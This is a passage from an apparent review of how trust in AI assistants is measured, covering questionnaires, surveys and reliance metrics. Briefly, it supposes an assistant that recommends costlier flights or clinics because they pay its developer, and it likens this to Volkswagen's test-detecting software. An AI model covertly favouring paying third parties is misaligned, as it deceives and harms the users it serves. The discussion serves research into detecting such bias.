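| The developer intends to serve the user | How it makes money, what it does with users' data, outside audits, and penalties for breaking its promises |

Accuracy tests can provide much of the evidence that an assistant is competent, at least where there is an agreed right answer, but they cannot justify alignment trust. The assistant that favors airlines that pay its developer might find two flights that leave at about the same time, one for $350 and one for $420, and recommend the $420 flight because that airline has paid. Everything it tells the user about prices and times may be true, so it could get a perfect score for accuracy. To detect the bias, researchers would have to keep the flights the same and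 change only which airline pays. If the recommendation changed too, they would know that the payment had influenced it.

A long record of good behavior has the same weakness if the assistant never had to choose between the user's interests and someone else's. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) discusses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats female employees well only because he fears legal penalties. The employees can predict that he will behave properly, but they can't tell from his record what he would do if the penalties disappeared.

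Accuracy tests can still give a user reason to doubt an assistant's alignment, although good answers are not enough to rule out misalignment. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained on posts from a Reddit forum where people without medical expertise discuss illness. Its advice might sound convincing but be unsafe. They treat this as accidental misalignment because the assistant does not do what its developers wanted. Doctors who graded its answers would probably discover the problem.

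Researchers can test part of alignment trust by stating it as a contract. Jacovi and colleagues say that a developer's intentions take effect through the contracts its model is able to keep. For example, a contract could require an assistant to recommend the cheapest suitable flight regardless of who pays the developer. Passing a test of this contract would be good evidence about the current assistant, but little evidence about what the developer will do next year or whether it sells users' travel plans to advertisers in the meantime.

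Users are poorly placed to judge developers because, as Gabriel and colleagues point out, developers know far more than users about what an assistant optimizes for and which safety checks it has had. They recommend that developers publish claims precise enough for outsiders to disprove, have separate teams test the models, and monitor assistants after release. They admit that a claim nobody has disproved may still be false. A company can also improve its reputation immediately by signing a set of principles, and may suffer little if it breaks them, so Gabriel and colleagues want regulators and independent auditors to check on companies.

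Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of a company betraying its customers' trust. Volkswagen had installed software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official tests but not in normal driving, so trust based on the test results was misplaced.

People may also bring expectations from other relationships. Someone who asks an assistant for medical advice may expect it to be committed to their health, as a doctor would be. Gabriel and colleagues note that doctors share their patients' goal of good health and have a long tradition of professional standards, while an AI developer's goals may conflict with its users'. It can also be unclear who the developer is, since one company may build the underlying model and another the app. A survey that asks whether people trust "the developer" should therefore name the company.

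### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Many philosophers would object to the idea of alignment trust in a machine. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust, which another person can betray, from reliance, which can only end in disappointment. If a stool breaks under someone, they may be hurt and annoyed, but the stool has not betrayed them. Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, describe trust as including a belief in the other's goodwill as well as their competence. This resembles the distinction between alignment and competence, except that a machine has no goodwill.

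Ryan applies this objection to AI. People can be confident in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. This is enough for trust on the rational account, which treats trust as just a prediction about how someone will behave. Ryan considers that mere reliance. The affective account requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill, but AI feels nothing toward its users. The normative account requires the trusted party to be responsible for doing what it ought to do, but no one can hold an AI system responsible.

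Ryan compares AI to a broken elevator, which can disappoint people but not betray them. Similarly, users of eBay rely on the website to work but trust the company to deal with fraud. Ryan argues that if people describe AI as trustworthy, companies may find it easier to avoid blame for what their products do. The argument is limited to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and current assistants are much more general. But it depends on whether a system has feelings and can be held responsible, so greater skill would not refute it.

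One reply, from Katherine Hawley, is that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example of a person who counts on a colleague to bring lunch. If the colleague has never agreed to do so, this is only reliance. If the two regularly eat together and talk about the next day's plans, the colleague may have made a commitment, and the person could reasonably feel betrayed if the colleague brings nothing.

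Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, revises Hawley's definition and calls trust in someone to do a particular thing contractual trust. Jacovi and colleagues borrow the idea from Hawley and Tallant. However, the two philosophers' account bases trust on commitment, so it does not by itself extend to machines. They hold that people merely rely on a shelf to hold books, because a shelf has no commitment to do so. A chatbot seems just as unable to make a commitment, but the company that sells it can make one. This suggests that users rely on the chatbot and trust the company to keep its promises about it.

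Even that is disputed. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups, but Bennett (2023) argues in *Trusting groups* that the commitment account can be extended to them.

Jacovi and colleagues defend the word "trust" on different grounds, arguing that people attribute intentions to AI systems, so "reliance" does not describe their attitude well. Ryan would call this misplaced trust. Manzini and colleagues accept that AI cannot truly betray anyone but think that people can still trust it, because its complexity and autonomy leave them uncertain about what it will do. *Caveat usor* (2023) avoids the question of motives by describing one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether something is doing its job properly. People could have that attitude toward a chatbot or an elevator.

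For measurement, this dispute is largely about terminology. If Ryan is right, the man with the sore calf relied on the chatbot rather than trusted it, and his belief that its answer was sound was part of that reliance. Researchers would still need to know whether his belief was accurate and whether it would have changed if the chatbot had been worse.

The dispute matters more when researchers ask about motives. If Ryan is right, researchers should ask about the company's honesty or goodwill, and a patient who says the chatbot cares about them may have misunderstood what it is. After a chatbot makes a serious mistake, researchers could ask users whether they feel disappointed or betrayed, and by whom. The answers would help show whether users thought the chatbot had intentions or thought its maker had broken a promise.

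In one of Tallant's examples, Hilary is sure that an online store will deliver a present by Christmas, as it has promised, but she buys from a local store to support that store. Under Hawley's definition, she distrusts the online store, because she believes it has made a commitment but does not rely on the store to meet it. Under Tallant's revision of the definition, she trusts the online store, because she believes she could rely on it if she needed to. Researchers who find that patients are not using a chatbot could therefore ask them whether they think they could depend on it if they had to.

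Hawley also describes two armed strangers who meet in a desert. Neither has promised not to shoot, so she thinks it would be inappropriate for either to trust or distrust the other about this, even if each can predict what the other will do. A low trust rating for a chatbot's privacy may therefore be ambiguous, because some patients may think the company will break its promise while others may not think it made one. Researchers should ask patients what they believe they were promised before asking how much they trust the company.

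## Asking users how much they trust

Researchers usually measure how much people trust an AI system by asking them. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Trust is an attitude, so asking about it is more direct than inferring it from behavior. But people's answers also depend on the wording of the questions, and a questionnaire about trust may partly measure something else.

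### How a questionnaire works

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements, such as "The system is reliable". People rate each statement, often from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. Several statements are better than one because any single answer can mislead. A patient might rate a chatbot's reliability low only because it was offline last week, but that rating affects the average less if it is one of ten.

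Researchers check first whether people answer similar items similarly. They call this the questionnaire's reliability, which has nothing to do with how reliable the AI is. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has *k* items that vary equally, and the average correlation between two items is *r*, then

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Twenty such items give 0.90, although the individual items are no better. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) recommends an alpha above 0.7 for a new questionnaire and above 0.8 for an established one. It also recommends staying below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat each other.

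Validity is harder to establish. A questionnaire is valid if it measures what researchers intend it to. People might answer ten items consistently because they like the chatbot's friendly manner, and their average score would then measure liking rather than trust. To rule this out, researchers check whether scores are higher for good systems than for bad ones, whether they correlate more with related attitudes than with unrelated ones, and whether they predict people's later behavior.

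Researchers also want to know how many separate attitudes the answers reflect, which they call the factor structure. Suppose a questionnaire asks patients about a chatbot's accuracy and about its privacy. If patients who rate one highly often rate the other poorly, the questions will fall into two groups, and an average of all the answers will describe neither attitude well. Factor analysis identifies such groups from the correlations between items. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to look for groups and confirmatory factor analysis to test a grouping they proposed in advance.

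### The Jian scale

The questionnaire researchers use most often comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. They worked from people's responses rather than a theory of trust, asking people to describe trust and judge how closely various words related to it. They then used a statistical method to sort the words into clusters and wrote 12 items based on two clusters, one for trust and one for distrust. Five items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system". People rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

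The HRI Scale Database, a catalog of questionnaires at George Mason University, rates how carefully researchers built each one. The Jian scale meets 6 of its 13 criteria (46 percent). It has no definition of trust, no reported measure of reliability and no test of validity. People judged single words during its development, but the published items are full statements, and there is no explanation of how the words became statements. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), the database's entry on a later questionnaire, gives it 62 percent. That questionnaire comes with a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, similar to Mayer and colleagues' definition, but the reviewers judged that the final items did not capture it.

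These ratings concern how the scales were built, and a poorly documented scale may still work. But some of the Jian items are doubtful for other reasons. "I am familiar with the system" counts toward trust, but a patient may be familiar with a chatbot because it has misled them many times. "The system provides security" suits a burglar alarm better than a symptom checker. None of the items specifies a contract, so someone who rates a chatbot as dependable could be thinking of either its medical advice or its spelling.

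*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale itself skews people's answers toward positive ratings. It also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. The bias matters most when researchers interpret a score on its own. If the scale adds half a point to everyone's rating, an average of 4.3 looks like mild trust when people's real attitude is 3.8, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Comparing two chatbots' scores would be safer, provided that the scale inflates both equally.

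Many other researchers do alter it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even that change could matter, because people judge a technology differently depending on what researchers call it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines changes to the Jian scale, warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Akyurt's thesis, *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (2026), covers 63 studies published between 2023 and 2026 and records whether each study kept all the items of its scale and whether it adapted them. Readers need this information to compare two scores reported under the same scale name.

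### Trust and distrust

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,485 American adults. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, one system performing well and the other badly, and rated both on the Jian scale. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

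A single-factor model fit the answers poorly, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fit better. The correlation between the two scores was −0.70, much weaker than Jian and colleagues had found. Much of that correlation comes from showing everyone one good and one bad system, which pushes trust and distrust in opposite directions. The effect sizes that Scharowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about −0.5 when system quality is held constant.

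If trust and distrust are separate, a single score can hide large differences between people. Suppose three patients rate the same chatbot.

| | Each trust item | Each distrust item | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Chooses the midpoint every time | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Has seen it do very well and very badly | 6 | 6 | 4.3 |

All three scores are close to the midpoint, but the first patient has almost no opinion and the third has two strong ones. Separate scores would also help researchers find out whether users distrust a bad system. Jacovi and colleagues count such distrust as a good result, but only 6 percent of papers measure and report distrust, according to a review that Scharowski and colleagues cite.

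The evidence for two factors is not conclusive, however. The better model still missed one of the three chosen standards of fit by a wide margin (0.103, where good fit means below 0.06). A more serious problem is that all the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which can produce a second factor even when there is only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that it has happened with questionnaires about usability and the look of websites. They keep the distinction because they think there are good theoretical reasons for it, and because the two scores relate differently to emotion. Trust correlated with positive feelings at 0.41, and distrust at only −0.17.

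Researchers could test whether trust and distrust are separate by including statements that express distrust without a negation, such as "I would double-check anything this chatbot tells me", and statements that express trust with one, such as "I would not hesitate to follow its advice". If answers still group by meaning, trust and distrust are probably separate, but if they group by wording, the second factor came from the way the questionnaire was written.

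One of Scharowski and colleagues' examples also has a simpler explanation. They describe a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems and distrusts the scientific references it supplies, and they treat this as high trust together with high distrust. But writing poems and supplying references are different contracts, and the person may have one clear attitude to each. A questionnaire about references alone would have measured the person's attitude to them without a second scale.

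### What the scores respond to

Scharowski and colleagues also found that trust scores depend heavily on how well a system performs. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00, while the good car averaged 4.10 and the bad one 2.06. The type of system hardly affected the scores, although participants rated the cars much riskier, at 64 out of 100 on average compared with 27 for the chatbots and only 8 for the good chatbot. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires risk. People who watch a video of a chatbot comparing a mouse with an elephant have almost nothing at stake, so their ratings may reflect their opinion of its ability more than their trust in it.

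*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found similar results using written descriptions. In the first study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, an assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. Those who read about a system that performed well gave it trust scores 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher than those who read about one that performed poorly. The second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals, and found equally large differences.

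The scale therefore reflects both competence and alignment, but a single score can't separate them. A patient may give a chatbot 3 out of 7 because it makes mistakes or because it recommends whichever clinic pays its developer. All these experiments also tested large differences. A scale that distinguishes a chatbot that gets the color of the sky right from one that gets it wrong may fail to distinguish 90 percent accuracy from 80 percent, and most users face the smaller kind of difference.

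The Australian studies also found two factors, but the researchers kept the single score because people answered all 12 items so consistently. Scharowski and colleagues advise against doing this. One item, "I am wary of the system", belonged about equally to both factors in the first study. This is unsurprising, since people can be wary of something and still trust it.

Answering twelve items takes time, and doing so in the middle of a task can change how people treat the system. The Australian team therefore reduced the scale to three items, which ask how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short form also distinguished good systems from bad ones. It is short enough to use in the three-step test, which requires repeated measurements.

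The short form may not be much better than a single question. Its alpha was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation between them of about 0.92, so people answered them almost as if they were one question asked three times. The short form also has no negative items, so it cannot measure distrust separately.

### Questionnaires for language models

The Jian scale long predates chatbots that can hold a conversation, so some researchers have written new questionnaires. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trust-in-LLMs Index. Borrowing from research on coworkers, the index distinguishes affective trust, which comes from an emotional bond, from cognitive trust, which comes from judging someone's competence. The researchers wrote eight items, tested them on respondents simulated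 by GPT-4, and then surveyed 1,000 Americans, 521 of whom had used a language model.

The final version has six items and two factors, which the researchers call closeness and reliance. "Reliance" here refers to an attitude, because the index does not measure behavior. The two factors are hard to tell apart. They correlated at 0.94 in the final model, and some of the statistical criteria favored a single factor, so the researchers chose two partly on theoretical grounds.

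A bigger concern is that none of the remaining items is directly about accuracy. One of the two items that the researchers dropped said that language models mostly perform tasks competently and precisely, without hallucinations (made-up information). They dropped it because it did not belong clearly to either factor, and they argue that the remaining items carry the same information. But those items cover things like whether people spend a lot of time improving their prompts and whether they would feel dismay without language models. A devoted user who knows that the answers are often wrong could therefore score high. People who had never used a language model averaged 7.4 on a scale that starts at 6, compared with 14.6 for users. Non-users would be expected to score low whatever they think of the technology, because they have no prompts to improve.

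Another item combines trusting the results overall with "the last word is always mine". The researchers suspect many people responded only to the first half. Someone who agrees with the item might trust language models a great deal or insist on checking everything.

### When trust falls but reliance does not

Even a good questionnaire may not predict behavior. In the Australian studies, trust scores strongly predicted whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations. A model that included trust, personal characteristics and the system's quality explained more than 70 percent of the variation in intentions. But people had only read about the system, and they rated their trust and their intentions within minutes of each other. "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are also similar statements. The researchers point out that people don't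 always act as they intend, and call for studies of actual behavior.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) measured both in *PaperTrail*. They asked scientists and engineers at NASA to edit two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers while they worked. For one draft, the chatbot's answers came with ordinary links to source passages. For the other, participants used PaperTrail, a tool that splits each answer into separate claims, matches them with evidence in the papers, and marks claims that lack support and findings that the answer leaves out.

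Participants trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 after using the ordinary links. This is a medium-sized difference (*d* = 0.44). The researchers measured reliance by comparing each draft with the participant's final version. Someone who replaced 50 words in a 200-word text would score 0.75, and someone who changed nothing would score 1. The average was 0.73 with the links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which is not a statistically significant difference.

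Many participants blamed the time limit. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the chatbot was slow. One participant said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This fits Lee and See's account of reliance, in which circumstances can prevent people from acting on an attitude. PaperTrail was also harder to use than the ordinary links, and participants may have spent time learning it instead of editing.

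The result should be treated with caution because the researchers analyzed data from only 26 people and could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance. Another 12 had finished the study, but the researchers excluded them for reasons such as rushing through the tasks without using the tools, typing gibberish, or being unable to engage because the system was so slow. They made these decisions without looking at the main results. Still, people who rush through an editing task may be the ones who rely on the draft most, so excluding them could affect the study's findings about reliance.

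The measure of reliance also has a weakness. One participant questioned the chatbot to check the draft and then changed nothing, and the formula gives that person the same score as someone who never read the draft. The researchers also didn't grade the final texts, so it is unclear whether participants should have edited more. The language model was the same in both conditions, and only the information about its answers changed. Participants' lower trust may have been better justified, or PaperTrail may have made them too suspicious.

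In this study, participants with the ordinary links kept more of the model's text when they trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.57. With PaperTrail, the correlation was 0.06. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the tool removed this relationship, perhaps because its details reassured some people while the errors it revealed put others off. In a sample of this size, though, the first correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.8 and the second from about −0.3 to 0.4. The safest reading is that reported trust sometimes predicts reliance fairly well, and that a change in the interface or the time available may be enough to weaken the relationship.

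### National surveys

Surveys of the public use much simpler questions than these scales. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how far they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots and five other sources. Each person answered for two of six topics. The share who trusted chatbots at least "somewhat" was 38 percent for advice on personal relationships, 63 percent for elections, 67 percent for health, 69 percent for legal matters, 70 percent for climate change and 71 percent for public services.

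The survey has an advantage over the Jian scale because it names both the topic and what people are trusting the chatbot to do. On most topics, respondents trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media.

The exact percentages probably overstate trust in the country as a whole, because the sample contained too many language model users, who tend to trust chatbots more. Participants had signed up to a website for paid online studies, and 93 percent had used a language model, compared with 58 percent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds of trusting chatbots were roughly three to four and a half times as high for people who used them at least weekly as for everyone else.

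Even a perfect sample would not show whether the British trust chatbots too much. The 67 percent who trust them on health can't be compared with a chatbot's score on a medical test, because the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of answers. If chatbots gave good health advice 67 percent of the time, that would not mean 67 percent of people should trust them. Perhaps everyone should trust them somewhat, or nobody should if the mistakes are dangerous enough.

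Accuracy also depends on who is asking and what they ask. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time when people ask what a prescription is for, and 60 percent of the time when they ask whether a symptom is serious. Trust would be well placed if people who trust the chatbot mostly ask about prescriptions and people who doubt it mostly ask about symptoms. If it were the other way around, nearly everyone would be wrong, but the survey result would still be 67 percent.

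To tell these apart, researchers would need to collect real questions that respondents had asked, along with the answers from the chatbots they used, and have doctors grade the answers. They would also need a more precise measure than an answer like "somewhat", since two people may choose that word with very different expectations. Repeating the survey each year would not replace this work, because a rise in trust is as hard to interpret as a high level of it.

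### Whether a number can represent trust

Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, object to reducing trust to a number. They point out that nobody knows what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, or whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. A rating of 5 for a self-driving car may also mean something different when a failure would kill the passenger than when it would make them late.

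Benk and colleagues argue that even comparing average ratings to see which of two designs people trust more is unsafe if researchers don't understand the values they are comparing. For example, suppose everyone gives chatbot A a 4, while half the people give chatbot B a 2 and half give it a 6. Both average 4. But if people who choose 2, 4 and 6 expect a chatbot to be right 40, 50 and 90 percent of the time, respectively, the average expectation is 50 percent for A and 65 percent for B.

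Their objection is weaker when almost everyone rates one chatbot higher than the other, because the size of the steps between ratings then does not matter. The three-step test can often rely on such comparisons. But judging how much trust falls, or whether it ends at the right level, requires a number with a definite meaning.

Benk and colleagues also doubt that trust scores help designers. An experiment may show that people trust a chatbot more with one type of explanation than with another, but that does not tell a hospital which type to use, since a good explanation should lower trust in a poor chatbot. They think that comparing trust with trustworthiness could make the scores somewhat meaningful, but only after researchers have chosen the contracts, measured how well the system keeps each one, and measured trust in a way that fits those contracts. In their view, researchers have a clear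 method for this only with simple contracts such as accuracy.

They propose two alternatives. The first is to measure trust separately in every relationship around a system. In an orthopedic clinic where AI looks for small fractures in X-rays, for example, a data scientist who checks the model's performance, a surgeon who plans an operation and a patient who hears the diagnosis all deal with the AI differently. A single score for "trust in the AI" would hide these differences. The second is to start from things that designers can improve more directly than trust, such as whether an explanation is useful and whether people can criticize the system's output.

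The second proposal would help designers but would leave out what a person expects from the system, which is what warranted trust is about. It would be better to ask for a number that has a meaning of its own, as in "Out of 100 answers like this one, how many do you think would be right?" Researchers can compare the answer directly with the chatbot's accuracy, and the difference between 50 and 60 is the same as between 60 and 70. This works only for contracts whose fulfilment researchers can count, and there is no obvious equivalent for the belief that a company means well.

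### Why it is still worth asking

Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that people edited about as much with PaperTrail as without it, but the questionnaire ratings showed that participants had become more skeptical. Their comments suggested why this did not lead to more editing. Without the questionnaire, the researchers might have concluded that PaperTrail had no effect, and a designer might have given up on the tool rather than trying to make it faster and simpler.

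Behavior can hide people's expectations in other ways. Suppose two patients ask a chatbot about a sore calf, hear that it is probably a strain, and go to a doctor anyway. One thinks the chatbot is useless, while the other believed it but had already booked an appointment. Researchers who measure reliance only by behavior would put both patients in the same group, although the second may well stay at home next time.

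Asking also helps explain why people rely on a system they doubt. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach quickly over one they trust more but can't easily reach. A survey can test this by asking what else people could have done and why they didn't do it. Users who trust a chatbot too much may need better information about its mistakes, but that information won't much help users who already know about the mistakes and have no doctor.

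But the questions have to cover more than confidence. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, lists three elements of trust: vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude. It found that studies often don't include all three in their experiments and measurements. Researchers could ask the man on the sofa how many people out of 100 with his symptoms the chatbot would advise correctly, what he thinks would happen if it were wrong about him, and whether he could have seen a doctor that day. They can compare his first answer with how often the chatbot is right about swollen calves. If he answers 50 and stays on the sofa anyway, his other two answers may explain why.

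## Counting when users follow right and wrong advice

A questionnaire can show what the man with the sore calf expected of the chatbot, but not whether people follow its advice only when they should. To measure this, researchers give people questions with known answers, show them an AI's advice, and count how often they accept correct and incorrect advice. There are several ways to count, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same person.

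### Answering before and after the advice

Suppose that before he opened the chatbot, the man had already decided he had strained a muscle. He would have spent two days on the sofa with or without its advice, so his decision agreed with the advice but did not result from it. Researchers can separate agreement from reliance with a judge-advisor design. The participant, called the judge, answers a question, sees the advisor's answer, then answers again. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), much of the research with this design is about how people use advice from other people.

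*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives an ethical reason for recording users' first answers, before they see the advice. If a doctor misses a cancer after seeing wrong advice, it matters whether the doctor gave up a correct diagnosis because of the advice or would have missed the cancer anyway.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. For example, suppose a nurse judges whether each of 100 patients with a swollen leg has a blood clot. She answers yes or no, sees an AI's answer, and then answers again. Scans later show the correct answer for every patient. Her first answer matches the AI's for 60 patients, and she keeps it every time. It is right for 54 of them. They disagree about the other 40, where the AI is right about 22 and the nurse about 18. She switches to the AI's answer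 in 15 of the 22 cases where it is right and in 10 of the 18 where it is wrong.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Patients | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 54 | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance |
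| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance |

Under the usual labels, every right final answer counts as appropriate reliance and every wrong one as over-reliance or under-reliance. The share of "appropriate" outcomes therefore equals the nurse's final accuracy.

### One user, many scores

The nurse was right about 72 patients before she saw the advice, and the AI was right about 76. Her final answers are right about 77, because the advice led her to correct 15 mistakes and make 10 new ones. Researchers could also describe her in any of these ways:

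| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | (54 + 15 + 8) / 100 | 77% |
| Agreement rate: share of final answers that match the advice | (60 + 15 + 10) / 100 | 85% |
| Switch rate: share of disagreements in which she adopts the advice | (15 + 10) / 40 | 63% |
| Over-reliance: share of wrong advice that her final answer matches | (6 + 10) / 24 | 67% |
| Under-reliance: share of right advice that her final answer rejects | 7 / 76 | 9% |
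| Relative AI reliance: when she was first wrong and the AI right, share in which she switched | 15 / 22 | 68% |
| Relative self-reliance: when she was first right and the AI wrong, share in which she kept her answer | 8 / 18 | 44% |

From her accuracy and under-reliance, a hospital manager might correctly conclude that she uses the AI well. Her over-reliance shows that she ends up with the AI's answer two times out of three when it is wrong. The manager would need all three measures to decide whether she should keep using it.

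Some of the scores depend heavily on cases where the advice matched her own answer. Her agreement rate is high mostly because she had already given the AI's answer for 60 patients. Her under-reliance is only 9 percent because 54 of the 76 pieces of right advice confirmed what she already thought. She rejected 7 of the 22 pieces of right advice that could have corrected her, or 32 percent.

The switch rate leaves out cases where the user's first answer already matched the advice, but it doesn't distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. A similar measure for numerical answers is the weight of advice. It is the distance the person moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, so the weight is 0.75. That may be too much or too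 little, depending on the right answer.

Even measures with the same name can differ. In the main text of their review, Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, which gives the nurse a score of 16/24, or 67 percent. The formula in their appendix instead divides the number of right answers a person gave up by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 10/40, or 25 percent. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person was right at first. The nurse gave up a right answer in 10 of the 18 cases in which she could have made that mistake, or 56 percent. Comparing over-reliance across studies therefore requires knowing what each study counted and what it divided by.

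Researchers also need to report both over-reliance and under-reliance. If the nurse ignored the AI completely, her relative self-reliance would rise to 100 percent and her over-reliance would fall to 25 percent, but her accuracy would drop back to 72 percent. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) note in *Does More Advice Help?* that cognitive forcing functions, which are designed to make people think about a question instead of quickly accepting the advice, can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

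All of these counts treat a missed clot and an unnecessary scan as equally bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the payoff lost instead. Another objection is that counting outcomes means judging people in hindsight.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior, and narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies. Ten used what they call the traditional view, with the labels in the table above. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used an approach based on "dominance", the influence an AI system has on people's judgment. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance.

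According to Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the main problem with the traditional view is that many studies using it record only the answer people give with the AI's help. These studies therefore can't separate the effect of the advice from what people would have done without it.

Schemmer and colleagues count only the four outcomes in which the person and the AI initially disagree. They report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance as a pair, having proposed measuring reliance in two dimensions a year earlier in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). A perfect user would score 100 percent on both, but the researchers expect this to remain a theoretical goal because some AI errors follow no detectable pattern.

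They then separately define reliance as "appropriate" only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone. If the person keeps every answer that the AI agrees with, two comparisons settle this. The nurse does better than the AI if she keeps a right answer against wrong advice more times than she rejects right advice, and she does, by 8 to 7. She does better than her own first answers if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces, and she does, by 15 to 10. Her reliance is therefore appropriate by this definition, although she follows most of the wrong advice she gets. If she had rejected one more piece of right advice, she would only have equaled the AI, and her reliance would not have been appropriate.

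Schemmer and colleagues applied their measures to 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's verdict, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. When participants had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 29.6 percent of the time without highlights and 38.9 percent with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.05). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 71.9 percent of the time without highlights and 69.5 percent with them, which was not a significant difference.

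Participants kept 71.9 percent of their right answers when the AI gave wrong advice, so they switched to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Someone who switched at random in 29 percent of disagreements would get nearly the same scores, so it is doubtful that the 71.9 percent is a sign that people could often recognize wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues claim. The highlighted words seem to have helped a little, since people who saw them switched to right advice about 8 percentage points more often than to wrong advice. But the AI's help did not significantly improve accuracy in either group, so neither met the condition for appropriate reliance.

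People who reported more trust in the AI on the experiment's questionnaires had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. They accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice.

Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay participants, mostly recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. In about half the studies, the researchers acknowledged that their participants had little expertise or stake in the task.

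### Measuring the AI's influence

The third view comes largely from researchers who study doctors. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) names all eight outcomes and divides the AI's influence into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, algorithm appreciation. Some of the names are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means correcting a mistake by following right advice, which other researchers would not call over-reliance.

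They measure automation bias with an odds ratio. If a person makes *N* decisions, gives up *a* right answers for wrong advice and keeps *b* right answers against it, then

automation bias = [*a* / (*N* − *a*)] / [*b* / (*N* − *b*)].

For the nurse, this is (10/90) / (8/92), or about 1.28. A value above 1 means she gives up more right answers than she keeps. The same formula measures her resistance to right advice by comparing the 7 mistakes she kept with the 15 she corrected. This ratio is 0.43, so right advice persuades her more often than not. Cabitza and colleagues first called this second measure detrimental algorithmic aversion and now call it self-anchoring bias.

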